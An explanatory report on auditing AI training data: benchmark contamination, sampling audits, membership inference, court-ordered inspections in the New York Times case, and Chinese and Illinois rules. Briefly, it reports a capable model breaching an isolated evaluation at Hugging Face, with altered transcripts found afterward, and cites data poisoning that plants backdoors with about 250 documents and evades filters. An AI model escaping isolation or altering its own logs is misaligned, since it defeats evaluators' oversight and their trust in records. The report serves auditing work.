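Faulty tasks provided further evidence that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. Some hidden tests accepted only repairs that used a particular name, which the task description never mentioned. A model that supplies such a name has probably seen the original repair, so a faulty task can work as an accidental marker string. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details of a later release of the software.

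OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken, for reasons unrelated to contamination. Both reviews look careful, but OpenAI competes on these tests and has an interest in which ones people use. Outsiders can check its findings because the tasks are public.

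### Answers found during the test

A test can give a misleading score even if its questions are kept private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways answers can reach a model and argues that keeping the questions private blocks only one. The training data may include the medical case report behind a question, or news of an event that the question asks the model to predict. It may include so many similar puzzles that the model learns the pattern. The model may also find the answer while taking the test.

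Models that search the web regularly find the answers to test questions there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked one such system, Tongyi DeepResearch, through six medical tests. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test, the system opened a page that contained the answer. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 84.4% when its search had turned up only sites that tend to host tests. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical test.

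The overall effect was at most about 4%, smaller than these figures suggest, because the system could have answered many of the questions anyway. The comparison also assumes that questions with answers online are about as hard as the rest.

A record of the training data would not reveal any of this. The evaluator needs a separate log for each run that lists every search, page opened and file read. Disconnecting the model from the internet can prevent most of the problem, but even that may fail with a capable model, as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated. Angulo and colleagues note that an investigation of the case found altered transcripts, so the log has to be stored where the model can't change it.

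Few evaluators publish such details. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) asked developers to release their training data or publish figures on its overlap with public tests. Angulo and colleagues later examined 38 documents that report test scores, including developers' own reports, and found that 5% fully described their controls for keeping test questions out of training data. None covered all five routes. These figures are approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. The study also proposes a short form to accompany each score that allows "unknown" as an answer.

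### What secrecy costs

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from correcting its errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published on 12 June, reports that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. By then the test had been in use for a year and a half, and only a few problems were public.

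Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a quick correction either, since SWE-bench Verified was public for about as long before OpenAI reviewed it. But anyone could have reviewed it, while only people with access to FrontierMath could check most of its problems. AI models now make such reviews much cheaper, though a keeper that sends its questions to a commercial model must record the model's provider in the access log.

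Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the test, because the holder decides which models to test, when to publish, and whose complaints to accept. Owning the test can matter as much as holding it. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch AI may test any company's models on the 300 problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Unlike OpenAI, a rival can't inspect a problem it suspects contains an error.

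A keeper can give up some of this power without exposing the whole test. Because the Merkle root fixes the 500 questions in advance, an outside party can draw 30 at random. The keeper can then show those 30 to independent experts, or publish and retire them. If 10% of the questions had errors that an expert would notice, a sample of 30 would include at least one flawed question about 96% of the time. The keeper would add the experts' names to the access log.

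## Auditing the records

The keeper of a test can let outside experts audit its 500 sealed questions by showing them a sample of 30. An auditor can sample the training corpus in much the same way, though the corpus is 2,000 times larger and its owner may have something to hide.

### An audit in six steps

Suppose the developer of the example corpus wants an auditor to confirm that it had a valid training licence for each of the 200,000 documents it lists as licensed. The audit could run as follows:

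1. The two sides write down the claim before anyone looks at the data. They agree on which version of the corpus it covers and what counts as a fault, such as a contract that had expired or didn't mention training.
2. The developer hands over the manifest. The auditor computes its Merkle root and compares it with the one the developer lodged with an outside party before training.
3. The auditor draws a sample, using a random number that nobody could have known when the developer lodged the root. Several organisations publish fresh random numbers for purposes like this.
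4. The auditor traces each sampled document back to its source and forward to the training run.
5. The auditor looks for documents that should be in the manifest and aren't.
6. The auditor reports the result, along with everything left unchecked.

The third step stops the developer from tidying up only the documents that it expects the auditor to pick.

To trace a document back to its publisher, an auditor compares the stored file with the hash from the day of delivery, checks the publisher's signature and reads the contract. The auditor should then ask the publisher whether it made the delivery and held the training rights. Accountants do the same when they write to a company's bank instead of relying on statements the company supplies. To trace the document forward, the auditor follows the chain of hashes through each cleaning step to a training batch. Replaying the training step for that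 batch can then test whether the developer used it.

Sampling isn't always necessary. If forty publishers supplied the licensed documents, the auditor can read all forty contracts and sample only the documents each one covers.

The final report should specify the gaps. In this case, the auditor might state that forty publishers confirmed their deliveries but nobody checked the publishers' contracts with their authors. A novelist whose 2009 contract didn't mention training would then know that the audit hadn't settled her case.

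### How many documents to check

If a share f of the documents is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen documents include no faulty ones is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/f. Conversely, if n sampled documents contain no faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 documents that limit is 0.1%, which in the example corpus is 1,000 documents, four times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

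The table shows how many documents an auditor has to draw for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one.

| Faulty documents | Sample from 1,000,000 | Sample from 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 250 | 12,000 | 12 million |
| 1 | 950,000 | 950 million |

If a corpus contains 250 bad documents, the auditor has to examine about 1.2% of it, whatever its size. That is 12,000 documents in a corpus of one million, which would take one person about ten weeks at two minutes each. In a corpus of one billion, it is 12 million documents, which would take 200 people a year. A language model could read the documents much faster.

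All this assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they would recognise only half of the 250, they need to read about 24,000 documents for the same chance of finding one. Reading more documents wouldn't help against the poison in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, which filters flagged about as often as clean text.

Custody records can reduce the number of documents an auditor needs to check. If a user's complaint points to the software manuals, the auditor can use the records to sample only from that publisher's 10,000 documents. If 250 of those are bad, checking about 120 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

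A sample of the whole corpus also gives little information about its smaller parts. About 150 of 3,000 randomly drawn documents will be user uploads. If all 150 are clean, up to 2% of the uploads, again 1,000 documents, could still be faulty. An auditor who is mainly worried about users' consent should draw a separate sample of 3,000 uploads. If all of them are clean, the limit falls to about 50 faulty documents.

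An auditor who finds faults in a sample can estimate the total in the corpus. If six of 3,000 sampled documents are faulty, the estimate for a corpus of one million is about 2,000, with a 95% range of roughly 700 to 4,400. The auditor should also check whether the six faults have a common cause, since one bad contract could affect thousands of documents.

Sampling therefore suits claims about rates, where a few exceptions do little harm, such as that at least 99.9% of crawled pages have a dated entry or that the cleaning program did what the log describes. It doesn't suit a claim that the corpus contains no poison. It also doesn't suit a claim about one book, because even if the book were in the corpus, a sample of 3,000 would include it only 0.3% of the time. For that, the auditor needs a Merkle path or a search of the whole corpus. Finding the forum post with forty test questions also takes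 a search, because it is a single document.

### Looking for what the manifest leaves out

Sampling documents from the manifest can't reveal those it omits, so the auditor has to start from evidence outside the manifest and look up each item in it. Useful starting points are the files in the developer's storage, the crawler's network traffic, payments to data suppliers and the suppliers' own delivery receipts. If a publisher's receipts show 12,000 documents and the manifest lists 10,000 from that publisher, the developer has to explain the difference.

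An auditor who could sample from everything the training program read would easily find large omissions from the records. Suppose the developer trained on the 1,000,000 recorded documents and 60,000 others. A random sample of 52 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one unrecorded document.

In practice, the developer decides which storage the auditor sees and could keep the other 60,000 documents elsewhere. Some of the evidence should therefore come from sources the developer doesn't control, such as suppliers or the company that rents it computers. A certificate written during training, like the one in Liu and Sharma's system, would give the auditor a better list to sample from.

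### Testing the model instead

A novelist with no manifest to examine may still be able to query the model. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described a way to tell from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Models often respond differently to examples from their training data, for instance by giving more confident answers. The team trained a second model to recognise the difference and tested it on commercial classification services, using data that included hospital discharge records.

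The method works much less well on large language models, which may be trained only once or twice on each of billions of documents. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several versions of the method on models with up to 12 billion weights whose training data was public. In most settings, these versions did little better than guessing.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests also often flag items that merely resemble training data. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result to a jury, and the company responding by showing how often the same test wrongly flags similar items. A newspaper would face this problem with any wire story that many other papers also printed.

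Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to the method itself. Convincing evidence needs a known false positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a work the developer had not used. To measure it, the novelist would need copies of the same model trained on everything except her book. She can't make them, because she doesn't know the rest of the training data and training a large model costs too much. Comparing her book with books published after the model's training doesn't solve this, since newer books differ in other ways that the test may pick up.

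Even a known error rate can be too high for testing many works. Publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 108,000 of them even if OpenAI had used none.

Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so an imperfect test could still add to other evidence. It might also persuade a judge to order an inspection of the records. These uses seem reasonable as long as nobody claims a precise error rate for the result.

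Auditors can also test a whole collection instead of a single work. Dataset inference compares many texts that the developer may have used with similar texts that it can't have used, such as an author's unpublished drafts. A weak signal in each text can add up to a strong one over hundreds. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used this method on models trained on a public corpus and distinguished the parts used in training from the parts held back, with no false positives at a threshold of p < 0.1. However, their two groups came from a random split, which few authors can arrange. Published chapters have been edited and unpublished drafts often haven't, so an auditor could mistake the effects of editing for evidence of training.

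Zhang and colleagues accept planted markers, watermarked data and extraction of the work from the model as sound evidence. A marker works because its owner picks it at random. Suppose the novelist's publisher generates 1,000 random strings, puts one in the online edition and keeps the others secret. Later it checks which string the model assigns the highest probability. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the publisher knows the false positive rate without knowing anything about the training data.

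Markers are much worse at detecting use. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted trap sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Even with long traps repeated 1,000 times, they could pick the planted sentence out of a pair only about 75% of the time. A developer that deletes duplicates would remove most of the repetitions. Nobody can add a marker to a text that a crawler has already taken.

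Newer methods look for the general style of a dataset. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a model on an online clinic's conversations with patients but claims to have used only synthetic ones. The synthetic conversations looked like the training data on ordinary membership scores. A lower score is supposed to indicate training data, but after the company paraphrased the clinic's text, the clinic's conversations scored 0.411 and the synthetic ones 0.115. The likely reason is that synthetic text is simpler and easier to predict.

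Huang and colleagues instead have the model generate text freely, then compare its meaning and word choice with the clinic's data. Words typical of the clinic, such as "query" and "consult", survived both paraphrasing and distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's answers. The method did better than earlier ones in medical and legal tests. It can't identify a particular conversation, and Huang and colleagues warn that it could also help someone extract private data.

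| Method | What the owner needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The text, and usually the probabilities the model assigns to it | The model saw this text or something like it, with an unknown chance of error |
| Dataset inference | Many texts, plus similar ones that were certainly not used | The developer used some of the collection |
| Planted marker | A random string added before the crawl | The model saw a copy of the marked text, with a known chance of error |
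| Fingerprint | Part of the dataset and many of the model's answers | The developer fine-tuned the model on this data or very similar data |

A model might respond the same way whether it was trained on a purchased or a pirated copy of a book, so none of these methods can show which copy the developer used.

### Inspection in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

Courts can order a developer to open its data. According to Futurism, lawyers for a group of authors including Sarah Silverman were the first outsiders to see OpenAI's training data. They agreed to the terms of the inspection in September 2024. The inspectors had to show identification, sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement, and work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no network connection. A court filing quoted in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) allowed them to take notes but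 not to copy training data into those notes.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI separately in December 2023. In February 2024 it asked for, among other things, a "complete listing of every data sample in the Training Datasets", which is close to a manifest. That September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. Instead of a listing, it offered laptops in a tightly controlled "sandbox", a room in San Francisco. Much of the account of what followed comes from a motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the *Times* and other publishers, so it is one side's account. The plaintiffs say that nearly a dozen disruptions interrupted the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches already under way.

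On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the two virtual machines used by the publishers suing the company. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer tell where their articles had been used and had to redo a week's work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. According to eWeek, OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested and denied that any files were permanently lost.

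Whoever was at fault, the inspectors' only working record was on a machine run by the company they were inspecting. A neutral party could have stored a sealed backup each night without giving the publishers any training data.

The publishers now allege that the whole exercise was unnecessary because OpenAI had already searched for their content itself. They say they confirmed this only in April 2026, when OpenAI's witness testified a second time. By their count, the process involved at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on the process.

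Only a few people are allowed to see what such an inspection finds. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) restricts the most sensitive material mainly to outside lawyers, experts who sign an undertaking, and up to five named in-house lawyers who take no part in business or editorial decisions. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in another dispute over OpenAI's data, the court sealed even the size of one dataset.

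### Samples of deleted conversations

The same lawsuit also shows how a sample can be biased. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to see how often it repeated their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all logs it would otherwise delete. One of the court's concerns was whether the surviving logs would be representative, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). In June, Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it fair to infer that some users delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, a sample of the conversations users kept would understate how often ChatGPT repeated the publishers' articles.

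OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving new logs as of 26 September, except those of accounts linked to certain websites. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from Europe.

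The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI (2025) told the court that, by the publishers' admission, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their case. Someone who read 3,000 conversations at random would have at most a 16% chance of seeing one of these, so finding them takes a search. An order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the related cases, had OpenAI create two samples of five million rows each and search the users' prompts for the newspapers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall".

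The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations originally chosen for the sample of 20 million, mostly because it had since deleted them. If at most 1,200 of the rest are relevant, the 1.7 million missing conversations could easily change the answer. An auditor should freeze the sampled items as soon as the sample is drawn, and report any missing item rather than replace it.

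OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation. Judge Wang called it unusable, and the company supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By early November, nearly three years after the *Times* sued, the court had still not ruled on whether the training was fair use.

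### China's standard for traceable sources

China has the most detailed rule on traceable sources, in the *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) from SAMR, its market regulator. The specification took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended national standard, so it isn't binding in itself. Developers can use it to assess themselves, and outside assessors can use it too.

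The standard requires developers to record where their data came from:

- for a website, its address
- for another organisation or person, the dataset's name, the supplier and a legally valid contract, licence or authorisation
- for a user, the authorisation, the service and the user's identifier
- for fine-tuning data written by a model, the provider, the model's version and the date

These match the four sources in the example corpus. Developers must also label each training batch so they can trace its contents, and must not collect data that others have clearly placed off limits.

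An assessor checks the source details on at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. If all 1,000 crawled pages have an address, up to about 0.3% of the 700,000 pages, or 2,100, could still lack one. The assessor also checks the whole corpus for content such as banned political speech. People read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. A corpus could pass with tens of thousands of bad documents, which may be tolerable if they contain offensive text but not if they plant a backdoor. The standard recommends looking for poisoned data but makes that part of the assessment optional.

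As a custody record, this covers sources better than California's summaries but offers weaker proof. The standard does not require hashes or outside timestamps, so a developer could write the source entries the week before the assessment. It also has no test for unrecorded data. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a companion standard, expresses doubt that the companion's stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. Another Chinese text, reproduced by GMT8 Press, makes the much more general demand that providers ensure "legal and traceable sources of training data".

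### Does the Illinois audit cover data?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit rule applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

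Descriptions of the audit's scope differ slightly. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a check of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal controls. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, describes a check against the developer's own safety framework, which sets out how the developer manages "catastrophic risks" (DLA Piper, 2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists cybersecurity, internal governance and outside evaluations among the framework's subjects, but does not mention training data.

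Data records therefore probably fall outside the audit unless the developer includes them in its framework. A developer might promise there to hash all training data to protect against poisoning, and the auditor would then have to check whether it did so. Unlicensed books and leaked test questions are further from the Act's subject, so a developer could pass its audit every year without anyone looking at either. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring frameworks to cover custody records.

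### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Carahsoft reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, which rules out owning its shares. However, the auditor could still lose the developer's fees by being strict. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

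Publishers who inspect data in a lawsuit have the opposite incentive, since they benefit from finding something. But they must first pay for years of litigation, which few novelists could afford. They also look only for their own works, and nobody in such a case has a reason to search for poisoned pages or test questions.

Evidence from India suggests that changing who pays auditors makes them more honest. In the state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment that began in 2009, economists including Esther Duflo had auditors randomly assigned to some factories, paid from a central fund, and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

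Illinois could copy much of this. The Act already makes large developers pay fees, so the state could charge them for the audits in the same way and assign the auditors itself. A second auditor could recheck a random tenth of the first one's sample. If the first audit covered 12,000 documents, the second would cover 1,200 and take about 40 hours of reading.
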